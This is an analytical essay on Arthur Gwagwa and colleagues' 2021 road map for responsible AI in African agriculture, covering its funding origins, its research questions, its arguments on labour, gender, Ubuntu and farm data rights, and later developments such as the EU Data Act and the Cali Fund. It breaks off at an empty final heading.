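# Arthur Gwagwa's road map for responsible AI in African agriculture

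## How the road map came about, 2018 to 2021

In *Road map for research on responsible artificial intelligence for development*, Gwagwa, Kazim and colleagues (2021) set out questions for African governments, companies and universities to work through when they decide how far to use artificial intelligence (AI) in farming. The article appeared as a Perspective on 10 December 2021 in *Patterns*, a data-science journal from Cell Press, and contains no new experiment or survey. The authors describe how AI was being used in African agriculture at the time, then turn the problems they see into research questions. The result, which they call "a road map and not the road itself", is a long list of questions from which each country can build its own plan.

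The "AI4D" in the full title stands for artificial intelligence for development, meaning AI research and use aimed at development goals such as better harvests or health care. It is also the name of the funding programme that the road map came out of, led by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries. A smallholder farms a small plot, commonly under two hectares. Farms of that size cover about 40% of the farmland in sub-Saharan Africa, according to research that Gwagwa and his co-authors cite. The agricultural value chain runs from seed and fertiliser through the farm itself to processing and sale. The road map covers the whole chain, including government fertiliser schemes as well as robots in fields.

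Arthur Gwagwa, the lead author, was then at Utrecht University's Ethics Institute in the Netherlands, working on the ethics of autonomous systems, particularly in Africa. The six co-authors were Emre Kazim, Patti Kachidza, Airlie Hilliard, Kathleen Siminyu, Matthew Smith and John Shawe-Taylor. Smith worked for IDRC. Siminyu listed Mozilla as an affiliation in 2021 and had earlier been the regional coordinator of AI4D Africa.

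Readers easily confuse the road map with a later article in the same journal, because a bare reference to "Gwagwa et al." in *Patterns* could mean either. *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 8 April 2022) proposed Ubuntu, a southern African ethical idea that a person is a person through relations with other people, as a basis for AI ethics. It is not about farming, although it cites the road map once, on the danger that excessive automation may disrupt African ways of life.

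### A research agenda from the funder

The road map traces back to Smith and Neupane's *Artificial intelligence and human development*, a white paper that IDRC published in April 2018. Smith was a senior program specialist at IDRC, and Sujaya Neupane was a postdoctoral fellow in brain research at MIT. Britain's Department for International Development paid part of the paper's cost.

Smith and Neupane's argument has two premises. The first is that AI sharply lowers the cost of doing things on a large scale, whether cybercrime or health diagnosis. The second is that many low- and middle-income countries had weak regulation, patchy internet, few local datasets and few people able to build AI systems. They called the gap between those who can design and deploy AI and those who cannot the "AI divide". Together, these premises imply that the gains go mostly to people who are already well off, while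 the harms fall on people with little protection. If the world were to "continue blindly forward", they wrote, it should expect more inequality, economic disruption and social unrest, and in some countries political instability.

They took care to call this outcome likely and not inevitable, and they were frank about how little evidence they had. Hardly any empirical research existed on AI in poorer countries, and most thinking about its social effects was, by their own account, speculative. So what they proposed was research, in three areas:

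- **Policy and regulation.** Researchers should establish which AI systems and policies already exist in each country, which regulatory models work where institutions are weak, what AI does to jobs, and who is liable when an automated decision goes wrong.
- **Inclusive and ethical applications.** Here the questions were which tools work, for whom and where. The authors wanted testing for bias before and after release, and studies of how to bring the people affected into the design.
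- **Infrastructure and skills.** This covered AI expertise inside government, local centres able to lead their own projects, training for women and marginalised groups, and wider access to data and computing power.

They also wanted researchers in the Global South to run the work themselves, and suggested a global fund to build up AI research centres there.

Farming took up only a few pages, in the discussion of possible benefits. The most relevant example came from Makerere University in Uganda, where researchers photographed cassava plants with mobile phones and trained software to recognise disease from the pictures. Surveyors doing the same job on paper could take months. There were few examples because, as Smith and Neupane noted, most working AI systems were still in richer countries.

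The summary box at the head of the 2021 article repeats the white paper's "blindly forward" warning almost word for word, without a citation, but replaces "we" with those who invest in African AI research. The borrowing is unsurprising, since Smith co-wrote both papers. But the starkest sentence in the road map is therefore a general forecast from 2018 about all of AI in all poorer countries, rather than a finding about African farms.

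### Workshops, money and a survey of the continent

In *Combating inequality with responsible artificial intelligence*, IDRC credits the white paper as the basis for much of its later AI research funding. IDRC then began consultations with a workshop in Nairobi in April 2019, and a second followed in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, later that year. The Nairobi participants drew up a general plan for African AI, with recommendations on capacity building, governance and locally relevant research, and discussed how to get companies, universities and public institutions working together on it.

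These consultations led to AI4D Africa, a CA$20 million programme that IDRC ran with the Swedish International Development Cooperation Agency (Sida). It officially launched in December 2020, according to IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*, but AI4D's *Call for Proposals for Policy Research Centres* (2020) had already opened on 30 September, with CA$2.5 million for two centres, one in English-speaking and one in French-speaking Africa. IDRC at first described the partnership as lasting four years, but now dates it from 2020 to 2025. In its first year, the programme issued nine calls for its policy work. The winners, which received between CA$300,000 and CA$1.2 million each, included the think tank Research ICT Africa, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, and the African Union's development agency, which was to help draft a model AI policy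 for governments.

The second document that led to the road map, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Sub-Saharan Africa*, belongs to the same programme. This landscape report surveyed the state of AI across the region. Gwagwa, Kachidza, Siminyu and Smith wrote it, so four of the road map's seven authors had already worked together.

The road map dates the report to 2019 in its opening sentence and to 2020 in its reference list. The second date is closer, because the report cites a government AI readiness index for 2020 and a magazine article from 21 October 2020. The surviving text therefore cannot have been complete in 2019, though work on it may well have begun around the time of the workshops. In March 2021 the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, an institute in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices, posted a copy. It listed the report as Kachidza's *Responsible Artificial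 Intelligence in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2021), leaving out the other three names.

The landscape report's four areas are innovation, capacity building, policy and infrastructure. The white paper's "applications" area became "innovation", and its combined area for infrastructure and skills became two separate areas.

On innovation, the four authors found few local AI start-ups. Most of these built on platforms from large foreign technology companies, and most of the money came from corporate investment. On capacity, they saw more energy in volunteer networks than in universities. One network, the Deep Learning Indaba, had helped researchers in 26 countries put on their own machine-learning events in 2019, while university computer science departments struggled to collaborate with other disciplines. On policy, only Mauritius had a fully formalised national AI strategy, and only 17 of the African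 Union's 55 member states had comprehensive data protection laws. Poor infrastructure held back the other areas. Internet access was unreliable, computing power was scarce, and there was little labelled data (examples that people have tagged with the right answer so that a system can learn from them), especially in African languages.

In the landscape report, Gwagwa and colleagues warned mainly against the temptation to adopt wholesale the systems already in use in richer countries. They opposed "premature and unquestioning use of existing technologies without key adaptation". Those systems were developed without African problems in mind, so they may fail at the job and may harm local people and their rights. Failed imports also use up scarce money, and a government that has paid for one may lose interest in AI altogether. The white paper had given similar advice about regulation, telling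 poorer countries not to copy rules directly from abroad.

The authors deliberately left out individual sectors such as health care and manufacturing. They ended by recommending a series of papers, each setting out a research road map for one sector.

The agriculture article was the first, and its authors expected to follow it with others on health care, languages and governance. IDRC and Sida again provided the money, along with the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a nonprofit. The seven authors declared no competing interests, although one worked for IDRC. The article states both facts openly and does not read as promotion for IDRC. Still, IDRC paid for the research agenda, the survey and the road map, and the same IDRC employee helped write all three. The continuity between the documents is partly due to the people they share, and their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

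### What "responsible" means

In this literature, responsible AI broadly means AI that people design and use in ways that are ethical, transparent and accountable to those it affects. All three documents depend on some such idea, but only the landscape report formally defines it, using a quotation that describes responsible AI as the "ethical, transparent and accountable use of AI technologies", consistent with users' expectations, the organisation's values and society's laws and norms. The footnote cites a 2018 report by Accenture Federal Services, the arm of the consultancy Accenture that works for the United States government. According to ExecutiveBiz, that report advised US federal agencies on building trust in their AI systems. Accenture used nearly the same sentence to describe its own consulting practice in comments to the US standards agency NIST.

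A definition with that origin fits African farming poorly. Suppose a company trains a model on satellite images of a smallholder's field and sells the forecasts to a seed supplier. The smallholder is not a user of the system and has no part in either organisation, so user expectations and organisational values offer no protection. That leaves only laws and norms, and most countries in the region lacked a full data protection law by the landscape report's count. The paper also quotes an American consultancy's formula, although it warns against unadapted imports.

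By then, IDRC had its own definition of "responsible". Dalhousie University's *COVID‑19 Global South Artificial Intelligence and Data Innovation Program* (2020) carried a joint IDRC and Sida funding call in June 2020. In My Research Connect's *Call for COVID-19 Global South Artificial Intelligence and Data Innovation Program*, the funders explain "responsible" as inclusive, rights-based, ethical and sustainable. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* page now defines responsible AI as the practice of designing, developing and deploying systems that are "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable", with "safe" replacing "ethical". This definition is more demanding than Accenture's because it applies from the design stage and requires inclusion and respect for rights. It does not specify who decides whether a system meets these requirements.

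The road map does not define responsible AI, despite its title. Gwagwa and colleagues do define AI, quoting Smith and Neupane, as the area of computer science concerned with systems that people can teach, or that can learn, to make decisions and predictions in specific contexts. Readers have to infer what "responsible" means from the road map's questions, such as who should own data from a farm. Leaving the term undefined may suit a document meant for many countries with different laws and customs, but it also means that two governments could follow the road map, reach opposite answers, and both call the result responsible.

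### Why agriculture came first

The authors give two reasons for starting with farming, one about numbers and one about culture.

About 54% of workers in sub-Saharan Africa are in agriculture, according to a 2020 World Bank study that the road map cites, and in some countries the share is above 70%. The share is about 1% in the United Kingdom, and direct on-farm jobs make up 1.3% of employment in the United States. Gwagwa and his co-authors infer that AI will affect poor and marginalised people in Africa mostly through agriculture.

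More recent official data support the figure. *Employment distribution in sub-Saharan Africa (2022)*, from the data publisher Intelpoint, puts the share at about 52% for 2022, using the World Bank's World Development Indicators. Those numbers are modelled estimates from the International Labour Organization, so a gap of two percentage points is weak evidence of a real decline.

Farm employment is too narrow a measure for an article about the whole value chain, though. DevelopmentAid's *FAO adds to data coverage of employment in agrifood systems* reports that 64.5% of workers across Africa, including North Africa, had jobs in the food system in 2021, counting processing, transport and trade. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), about 70% of food-system workers in Africa and Asia are in agriculture itself. Roughly three in ten work in other parts of the chain, where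 software for logistics or pricing could reach them even if no machines were used in the fields.

The cultural reason is harder to check. Gwagwa and colleagues hold that farming reflects African values more than any other sector does, above all a communal approach to life and work. They write that in most African communities it is bound up with births, marriages and funerals as well as with food and income. They cite no study for this, and the claim is very broad given their insistence that each country is different. A cattle herder in northern Kenya and a contract worker on a South African fruit farm presumably relate to the land rather differently. But if farming does hold a community together, a government weighing up automation needs to consider more than wages lost and output gained. Gwagwa and colleagues want someone to assess the effect on communities before the machines are introduced.

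## What the 2021 paper argues and asks

Gwagwa and colleagues argue that each African country has to decide task by task whether farming needs more AI, less AI or none. They use "descaling" to mean cutting back the use of AI in a task or leaving the task to people. They also want an assessment before anyone automates part of the agricultural value chain. It would cover the effects on human rights, the environment, local culture and "agricultural justice", a loose term they connect with the rights of historically marginalised groups.

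Everything else in the article depends on this demand. The question of which assessments should come first appears in identical words in two of the road map's ten groups of questions, and in two other wordings earlier.

In their conclusion, however, the authors argue that African countries can skip the earlier stages of innovation only if they quickly build the data systems that AI needs. Otherwise they will have to make do with obsolete tools. Waiting could therefore do harm too, and the authors never weigh that harm against the harm of going ahead too soon. A sensible balance probably depends on how easily a country could reverse a decision, but the road map does not separate decisions that are easy to reverse from those that are not. A government can switch off a drought-warning service next season if it works badly, but it cannot easily undo the merging of hundreds of small plots to make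 room for driverless tractors.

### The ten groups of questions

The table gives one question from each group, in shortened form.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Logistics | How can governments rely on automated decisions to run schemes that supply farmers with seed and fertiliser? |
| Food production | Could software for spotting crop disease also work for livestock, and what would that do to the skills of vets? |
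| Geospatial data | Which rules ensure that satellite and location data benefit smallholders? |
| Climate | How can farmers get timely local information about droughts and floods? |
| Ethical and social impact | Which assessments should come before a decision to automate? |
| Gender | Will AI improve the terms on which women take part in farming? |
| Automation and labour | How is AI changing the balance between capital and labour? |
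| Capacity | What helps or hinders engineers who want to work with lawyers and people in the media? |
| Global value chains | Which legal and ethical issues must Africa settle to reach world markets? |
| Data | Which rules would protect ownership of data and make clear where others may use it? |

The questions differ widely in how they could be answered. The capacity group includes one about current research budgets, which a few funding agencies could answer from their own accounts. The labour question would take years of farm surveys. Fieldwork could not settle the two questions the authors add in the conclusion, about how algorithms and their designers should act and what ethics will apply in the future.

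### Robots, wages and hired machines

Gwagwa and his co-authors argue that the effect on jobs depends on what the AI does. Robots that pick crops or pull weeds compete with people paid to do that work, but software that predicts the weather or calculates fertiliser doses mostly does not. If such software raises yields, farms may need more workers at harvest. The authors expect robots to spread slowly in sub-Saharan Africa because many farms are very small and farm wages are low. They conclude that the harm to farm labour could be "substantially less" than in rich countries.

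This example uses invented numbers to show how wages affect whether a farm robot is worth buying. Suppose a weeding robot costs 6,000 dollars a year to own and run. To cover that cost, it must replace 200 days of hired labour a year if the daily wage is 30 dollars, but 1,500 days if the wage is 4 dollars. A family with one hectare hires far fewer than 1,500 days of labour a year, so it has no reason to buy the robot.

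But the family doesn't have to buy the robot. Earlier in the same article, the authors praise phone apps that let farmers hire machines such as combine harvesters from rural entrepreneurs, and Hello Tractor, a platform for ordering tractor services on demand. If fifty farms shared the robot in the example, each would pay 120 dollars a year and recover the money by saving 30 days of labour, which many small farms could do.

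The total is still 1,500 days of work, though. Hiring a machine gets around the obstacle of small plots but not that of low wages. The outcome then depends on how much work the machine can do in a season. A combine harvester that moves from village to village might replace 1,500 days of cutting by hand, while a slow weeding robot might not. If the machine is fast enough, workers lose paid work on all fifty farms. The authors describe machine hire as good for the farmer and the machine's owner, which may well be true, but they don't mention the workers who used to harvest the wheat.

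Their land figure also limits the argument, because it means about 60% of the farmland is in farms larger than a smallholding. Many of those farms are still modest, but on a commercial estate only low wages protect workers from being replaced by machines, and that protection shrinks as machines get cheaper. If the robot in the example cost 1,500 dollars a year, it would need to replace only 375 days of work at the 4-dollar wage to cover its cost.

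A machine's effect also depends on whose labour it saves. A family that stops weeding its own field by hand is spared drudgery and keeps the harvest, but a neighbour whom the family used to hire loses income. The authors' comparison of robots and wages treats both kinds of work as farm labour, although only the neighbour is worse off. The argument explains quite well why few African smallholders owned robots in 2021, but it is a much weaker forecast of who will lose work.

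The article introduces all this with a forecast from the accountancy firm PwC that 3% of jobs would be at risk of automation by the early 2020s, almost 20% by the late 2020s and 30% by the mid-2030s, rising to 44% for workers without higher education. Gwagwa and his co-authors say that PwC analysed more than 200,000 jobs in 29 countries, but they don't name the countries. According to the Budapest Business Journal, 27 belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the other two were Singapore and Russia, so the analysis included no African country.

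The percentages in PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?* are medians for those 29 countries. PwC's *What jobs first at risk from automation?* warns that the firm's estimates rest mainly on what is technically feasible, so the real extent of automation may be lower. Low wages are an obvious reason for a farm to keep people in jobs that could be automated. The road map's own argument about wages is therefore a good reason not to apply PwC's numbers to African farms, and the road map would lose nothing without the forecast.

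### Women farmers

According to the paper, women make up nearly half of Africa's agricultural workers. Many do not have equal ownership with men of the land they work on, cannot get loans, and lack training, seed and fertiliser. In some places the law restricts their access to these resources. Commercial farming depends on networks and technology that women often cannot access, so few of them work in the more productive parts of the sector. Low income leaves them without the capital to expand.

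The authors worry that AI will learn this pattern and repeat it. For example, a lender might train a credit model on its past loans. If the lender made few loans to women, the model has few examples of women who repaid, and if it favoured borrowers with land titles, the model will probably favour them too. A woman who farms well on her husband's land gets a poor score and is refused a loan, and that refusal becomes part of the data for the next model.

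They also describe how Twiga Foods, a start-up that worked with IBM, used AI and related technologies to help women build credit scores when they applied for unsecured loans for their small businesses. Such tools can therefore improve or restrict women's access to credit, depending on what the lender counts as evidence.

The article cites general evidence that AI systems can be biased and that women farmers are at a disadvantage, and infers that farm algorithms will disfavour women. This is plausible, but the article gives no case of such harm on an African farm. Yet one of the road map's questions is in what ways agriculture reflects the bias, which assumes that somebody has already shown that it does.

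Better data would also solve only part of the problem. If women harvest less because nobody sells them fertiliser on credit, an accurate model will predict smaller harvests for them, and a lender that follows the model will go on refusing them. Gwagwa and his co-authors seem to see this, since they ask not only about bias in algorithms but also about safety nets and policies that deliberately include women. But they do not separate algorithmic bias from the injustices that accurate data would record, and a government that bought a "fair" lending system could easily believe it had dealt with both.

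### Ubuntu and a "second wave of displacement"

Colonial governments moved African families from productive farmland to dry, poor land. The authors end their article by warning that AI should not cause a "second wave of displacement". They worry that more intensive farming could exhaust the soil and drive subsistence farmers into cities that are not ready for them. People could also lose work and the communal way of life that the authors see in farming. Technology could even take over care that people now give each other, which the authors regard as a vital part of Ubuntu.

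The comparison is uneven. Colonial governments used law and force, whereas a farmer who cannot compete with an automated estate loses out through prices and debt, and the remedies would be different. The authors name no community that AI has displaced. But they reasonably argue from history that people who have already lost land to an outside plan for improvement have grounds to ask who gains from the next one.

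In their 2022 article on Ubuntu, Gwagwa and colleagues extended the argument from farms to AI ethics as a whole. They noted that AI guidelines worldwide, most of which come from rich countries, agree on principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy but disagree about what these mean and how to apply them. Respect for autonomy, for example, usually means letting an individual decide without undue pressure, but in the African tradition they draw on, the community helps a person to choose well. They proposed Ubuntu as a guide to applying the shared principles, not as a replacement for them.

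They also took up the objection that Africa is too varied to have one set of values. They answered that this insistence on difference serves a "neoliberal divisive agenda" and keeps Africans from acting together. That is a political reason for wanting unity, and it does not show that a farmer in Senegal and a farmer in Lesotho share an ethic. Their answer is also in tension with the road map, which avoids prescribing a plan because each country is different.

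Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, criticized the proposal because Gwagwa and his co-authors describe Ubuntu through values such as solidarity, harmony and hospitality, which Yilma considers generic and not clearly unique to Africa. Yilma also asks how a software developer would build Ubuntu into a product. Yilma looked for Ubuntu in the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's reflected it, and only indirectly, through a list of concepts that included peace and solidarity. The African Union's continental strategy of July 2024 mentions Ubuntu, but only calls for ethics guidelines that "respect" such values.

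The survey covers only five strategies, and Yilma concedes that Ubuntu may never have been a major value system in Egypt or Mauritius. It shows that the governments made little use of Ubuntu, but not whether Ubuntu could guide them if they tried to apply it. Yilma's question about the developer addresses that second issue and is harder to answer.

In *Beyond a buzzword*, on the blog Afrika Techno Policy, Nyamnjoh (2025) made the related complaint, without naming Gwagwa, that writers on AI ethics list the usual problems, introduce Ubuntu as the communal alternative, praise care and solidarity, and then stop. Often nothing in their analysis would change if they had written "fairness" or "sustainability". The road map largely fits this description. It asks AI projects to respect Ubuntu, but none of its ten groups contains a question that only someone who held to Ubuntu would ask.

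Nyamnjoh does find exceptions, including consent to the use of data. Under the usual model, a company could sign up the farmers in a village one at a time. But data about one field can reveal a lot about neighboring fields, so on a relational view the village also has a say. Ubuntu would make a practical difference here, because a company might still lack permission after individual farmers had signed.

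Another exception is a feminist critique by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can keep women marginalized. Their critique is directly relevant to the road map because Gwagwa and his co-authors want AI to protect communal customs but also blame "culturally sponsored gender discrimination" for women's exclusion. If a village's custom is that land passes to sons, a lending tool that ignored land titles would help the daughters and weaken the custom. Gwagwa and his co-authors do not say which aim should take priority, so a government that followed their advice would have to choose.

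The best reply so far comes from Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), who try to put Ubuntu into practice in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*. They agree that earlier writing on Ubuntu and trust in AI tends to be somewhat superficial. They offer four principles (communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and openness about the reasons for design choices) and apply them to the stages of software development. Communities help set the system's goals, decide with the developers which data to use, and agree on what counts as success. After release, a committee that represents everyone involved reviews the system regularly, and developers can return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

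Amugongo and colleagues use antibiotic prescribing and education as their worked cases, but a crop-advice service could follow the same steps. The steps partly answer Yilma, because a developer could act on them. They answer Nyamnjoh less well, since designers who have never heard of Ubuntu also hold workshops with users and audit their systems. Collective consent departs most from ordinary practice. Amugongo and colleagues admit that they cannot yet measure whether any of this increases trust.

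### What the road map leaves open

The 2021 article contains no field data, does not rank its questions and does not say who should answer them. The authors say that it is only a road map and that each country must work out the details. That is a fair reason to leave out country detail, since nobody could write one plan for both Mauritius and Mali. It does not excuse the lack of priorities, because a ministry that can afford two studies needs some help choosing between dozens of questions, even if the final choice is its own.

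Some of the article's evidence is weak. It relies in several places on magazine pieces, company websites and blog posts, and one of its figures has not held up. The authors write that digital technology "is expected to" use 20% of the world's electricity by 2025. They took this from a 2017 article on the Guardian Environment Network, but its headline said only that a "tsunami of data" could use that much.

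It did not happen. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Phones, computers and networks would have had to use about twelve times as much as all the data centres to bring the total to a fifth. The paper therefore overstates electricity use, one of the drawbacks that the authors ask African governments to consider, but the mistake does not affect its main argument, which is about land and work.

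A bigger problem is that there is no one to answer the questions, and a comparison with responsible innovation shows why. Responsible innovation means anticipating a technology's effects, involving the people affected and changing course in response, before the technology is in wide use. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, is the best-known account and lists four requirements: anticipation, reflexivity (examining one's own assumptions), inclusion and responsiveness. None of the road map's 54 references deals with this framework, although IDRC made "responsible innovation" one of the three pillars of its Africa programme, according to its *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading innovation research*.

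The road map does well on anticipation because it recommends assessments before automation. It is mixed on inclusion. The authors call for open dialogue with everyone involved, but in their summary they list innovators, policymakers and academics, but not farmers, as the people whose input is essential. They also expect dialogue to "dispel" suspicion of foreign AI projects, as if the suspicion were mostly a misunderstanding, though they accept that projects may have to change as a result.

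The road map falls short on responsiveness. The authors say that a country might descale AI, but not what finding should lead it to do so or who would have the power to stop a project already under way. A government could therefore commission and read every assessment on the list, then go ahead with the project as planned.

The authors suggest that independent universities in the region are best placed to do the research, but they also list "which entities should research these?" among their open questions. Their funder, AI4D, partly answered that question when it later supported a research network on farming and food, which gave grants to ten teams, according to *Enhancing Africa's agriculture and food systems through responsible and gender inclusive AI*. Most of the projects set out to develop or spread tools, such as systems for diagnosing crop disease or predicting yields, rather than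 to decide whether a task should use AI at all.

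## Who owns and gains from farm data, 2021 to 2026

Gwagwa and colleagues discuss data from tractor sensors, satellites and plant genomes, then ask, "If the data are collected on farms, should they not be farmer data?" The answer differs for each kind of data. A company usually needs a farmer's cooperation to record what she sprays on her maize, but it can photograph her field by satellite without asking her, and it may be able to download the maize's genetic code from a public database.

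"Ownership" is also an imprecise term here, because most legal systems do not treat a bare fact, such as the moisture of a patch of soil on a given day, as anybody's property. A law can instead give a farmer narrower rights of very different value: to see the data, to refuse a use of it, to receive a share of the income from it, or to take it to another company.

### Data from the field and the phone

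Whoever runs the service usually controls this data. One of the road map's examples is Apollo Agriculture, a Kenyan company that combines satellite images and soil data with records of farmers' behaviour, and offers farmers loans, seed and fertiliser. The farmers supply some of the data, but the company holds the combined records and the model.

In allAfrica's *AI and Blockchain Are Coming to African Farms* (2026), Olaoluwa Omoniyi Olarewaju says that data from thousands of farms can train models and guide decisions on lending or insurance, but farmers have little power over what happens to it after collection. Olarewaju co-authored a review of two decades of studies on AI and blockchain in farming. The review found that many existing approaches focus on what the technology can do and pay less attention to the rules for collecting and sharing information.

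Paying farmers for their data would probably help them less than letting them take their records to another lender. Suppose a company earns 1 million dollars a year from the records of 500,000 farmers and gives half of it back, so each farmer gets one dollar. Suppose also that one of them borrows 200 dollars for a year at 30% interest, and that a rival lender would charge her 20% if it could see that she has always repaid. Taking her records to the rival would save her 20 dollars. These numbers are invented, but the difference is likely to be real, because one farm's data is worth little to a company that has data from half a million others and much more to a farmer who needs a loan.

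A right to transfer data can also harm farmers. Their records show bad harvests as well as good ones, and a lender may refuse anyone who won't hand over the full record. Farmers would then need some protection from pressure to share their data, as well as the right to share it.

A rule that farm data belongs to "the farmer" also depends on who counts as the farmer. If a woman works land registered to her husband and the account is on his phone, the rule could easily give him the rights to a record of her work. The road map's questions about data ownership and women's exclusion are in separate groups, and it never connects them.

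### The merger that did not happen

Gwagwa and colleagues worry most about large foreign companies. They cite John Deere's bid to combine its data expertise with Precision Planting, a planting equipment maker that they describe as owned by Monsanto. They conclude that the deal can only increase access to the data needed for farm automation.

Deere's bid for Precision Planting had ended more than four years before the road map was published. Deere agreed to buy the business from Monsanto in 2015, the US Justice Department sued to stop the sale in August 2016, and the two companies called it off in May 2017. AGCO, another American machinery maker, bought Precision Planting later that year. The road map's account comes from a 2016 briefing by the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, and nobody seems to have checked what happened afterwards.

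The Justice Department's case was mainly about machines. The department calculated that the combined company would have at least 86% of US sales of high-speed precision planting systems. But the deal also involved data, which made it a defensible example in 2016. Monsanto's farm-data platform was to receive a near-real-time feed from some Deere equipment.

The road map's other example, Bayer's purchase of Monsanto, did go through in 2018, although the European Commission made Bayer license its digital farming products to a competitor, BASF. Concentration in seeds and pesticides is therefore a fair concern. It is less clear whether this gives Bayer or Deere much power over data from African smallholdings, because few smallholders own a machine that sends data to either company. A lender, a phone network or a fertiliser supplier is more likely to hold their records.

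### Two European laws

The road map presents the EU's Open Data Directive as a model for African policymakers and credits it with reining in "the corporate monopoly over high-value data". This misreads the 2019 directive, which mainly governs information held by public bodies, along with data from some publicly owned companies and publicly funded research. Its "high-value datasets" are government ones, such as maps, weather records and company registers. The directive comes closest to the road map's description where it limits exclusive deals between public bodies and private firms, but it does not require Deere or a crop-advice app to open its records to anyone.

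The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is much closer to what Gwagwa and colleagues wanted. People in the EU who own, rent or lease a connected product, such as a connected tractor, can obtain the data it generates. They can also have the company holding the data pass it to another firm, but not to one of the very large platforms that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers". The company holding the data may use the non-personal part only under a contract with the user. The road map could not have cited the Data Act, since the Commission proposed it only in February 2022.

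The Data Act gives rights to the user of a connected machine, so copying it unchanged would miss many African farmers. When a smallholder books a tractor and driver through a platform like Hello Tractor, the user is probably the tractor's owner, who would gain the right to data about her field instead of her. When the data comes from questions she answers on her phone, there may be no connected machine. An African version would do better to give some of the rights to the person who farms the land.

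### Satellites and public data

Whoever owns the satellite or the archive controls satellite data. Consent means very little here, since a farmer cannot opt out of an image that covers half a province, and nobody could sensibly pay her for it. She can still benefit from access, preferably to a forecast or a warning rather than to the images themselves.

The Open Data Directive is a reasonable guide to the road map's question about satellite data and smallholders, because a government that followed it would release maps and weather records free of charge in a form that software can read. Public agencies would bear the cost, since some African weather services sell data to help pay for their stations. If a ministry ended those sales without replacing the money, broken instruments could go unrepaired and make the free data unreliable.

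Free data also suits some farms better than others. The EU gives away images from its Sentinel-2 satellites in which each pixel is 10 metres across, so a one-hectare field covers about 100 pixels. In coarser images with 250-metre pixels, each pixel covers more than six hectares and may mix the fields of several families. An insurer that pays out when the pixel looks dry could refuse to pay a farmer whose crop has failed because her neighbours' crops still look green.

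Open data can even weaken a farmer's position. If a grain trader can afford an analyst and the farmer cannot, the trader learns before she does that the district is heading for a large harvest, and can offer her a low price early. The road map mentions yield forecasts for Rwanda and ten other African countries only as a benefit. They could help farmers, but only if farmers get them as early as buyers do. Governments could require this for the forecasts they pay for, which is more practical than a rule about who owns the data.

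### What African rules require

The African Union has mostly issued advice. Its Data Policy Framework, which its Executive Council endorsed in February 2022, recommends that member states write national data policies, set up independent data protection authorities and let data cross borders under safeguards. Its 2024 continental AI strategy names agriculture as a priority and urges governments to build good local datasets. Neither document binds governments or gives farmers rights they can enforce in court.

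The union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data binds only the countries that have ratified it. The union adopted it in 2014, but it did not have the 15 ratifications required to take effect until June 2023.

National law matters more. Kenya, for example, passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, and detailed regulations followed in 2022. People can see the personal data that an organisation holds about them, correct it, and receive it in a form that another company's software can read. An organisation that wants to use personal data commercially needs the person's express consent, unless another law authorises the use and the person has been told. The regulator has enforced the rules to some extent, fining digital lenders for misusing people's contact details.

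The Kenyan government also collects farm data on a large scale. It has registered several million farmers, recording details such as their location and crops, and has used the register since 2023 to distribute vouchers for subsidised fertiliser. The Data Protection Act requires the government to explain why it collects the data, but lets public bodies process data for public tasks without consent. Requiring consent would add little protection, because farmers who refused to register would lose the subsidised fertiliser. Limits on who else may use the register, and for what purposes, would protect them better.

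Another gap in the act, shared by most data protection laws, is that it covers only personal data. It protects a soil reading linked to a named farmer. Once a company has properly removed everything that could identify her, the act no longer applies, and the company can train a model on the readings or sell them. Farmers therefore have no legal say over most of the bulk data that makes farm AI valuable.

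Technology can make farmers' existing data rights hard to exercise. Olarewaju points out that a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter, protects wrong sensor readings as securely as correct ones. A Kenyan farmer may have a legal right to correct a mistake in a record that is designed to prevent changes.

### Genetic data

Digital sequence information is genetic sequence data from plants, animals and microbes, stored digitally. The road map presents it as an example of "exclusive data ownership rights", but the problem is nearly the opposite. The data is freely accessible in databases, as The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) explains, and companies use it to develop medicines, cosmetics and improved crops.

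Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement under the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity, a country can require a company to get permission before using a local plant for research and to agree on terms for sharing the gains, known as benefit-sharing. But a company that downloads the plant's genetic sequence may never need the plant itself. For example, a breeder abroad could improve a commercial variety using the sequence of a drought-resistant sorghum that farmers have kept alive for generations, and owe those farmers nothing.

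Gwagwa and colleagues write that African countries are pushing for rules that "impede the flow of information" and that the European Seed Association has "a different view", which they don't explain. Their summary is unkind to the African side. By 2022, African governments were proposing a 1% levy on retail sales of products based on biodiversity, which would raise money without restricting access to the data. The seed industry wanted to keep sequence data freely available to breeders. Open data can be combined with payment, and African plant breeders need the databases too.

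Governments agreed in principle to a shared scheme for genetic sequence data in December 2022. They set it up on 1 November 2024, at the COP16 summit in Cali, Colombia, through the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). Companies in sectors that use sequence data, including plant and animal breeding, are to pay into a Cali Fund, which began operating in February 2025. The suggested rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. These give the same amount only when profit is 10% of revenue. A company with revenue of 1 billion dollars and profit of 200 million would pay 2 million dollars under the profit formula but 1 million under the revenue formula, so a very profitable company would presumably choose revenue.

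But the rates are only "indicative", and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) noted that the decision contained non-binding elements. By October 2026 the fund had collected only 7,085 dollars, according to The Straits Times. The British firm Prozomix gave 5,000 dollars, the Belgian company E-BIOM gave 1,085 and Britain's TierraViva AI gave 1,000. The firm in the example would have paid about 141 times that total. Preparatory documents had mentioned a possible 1 billion dollars a year, which would require payments from a thousand such firms.

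### What governments did in Yerevan

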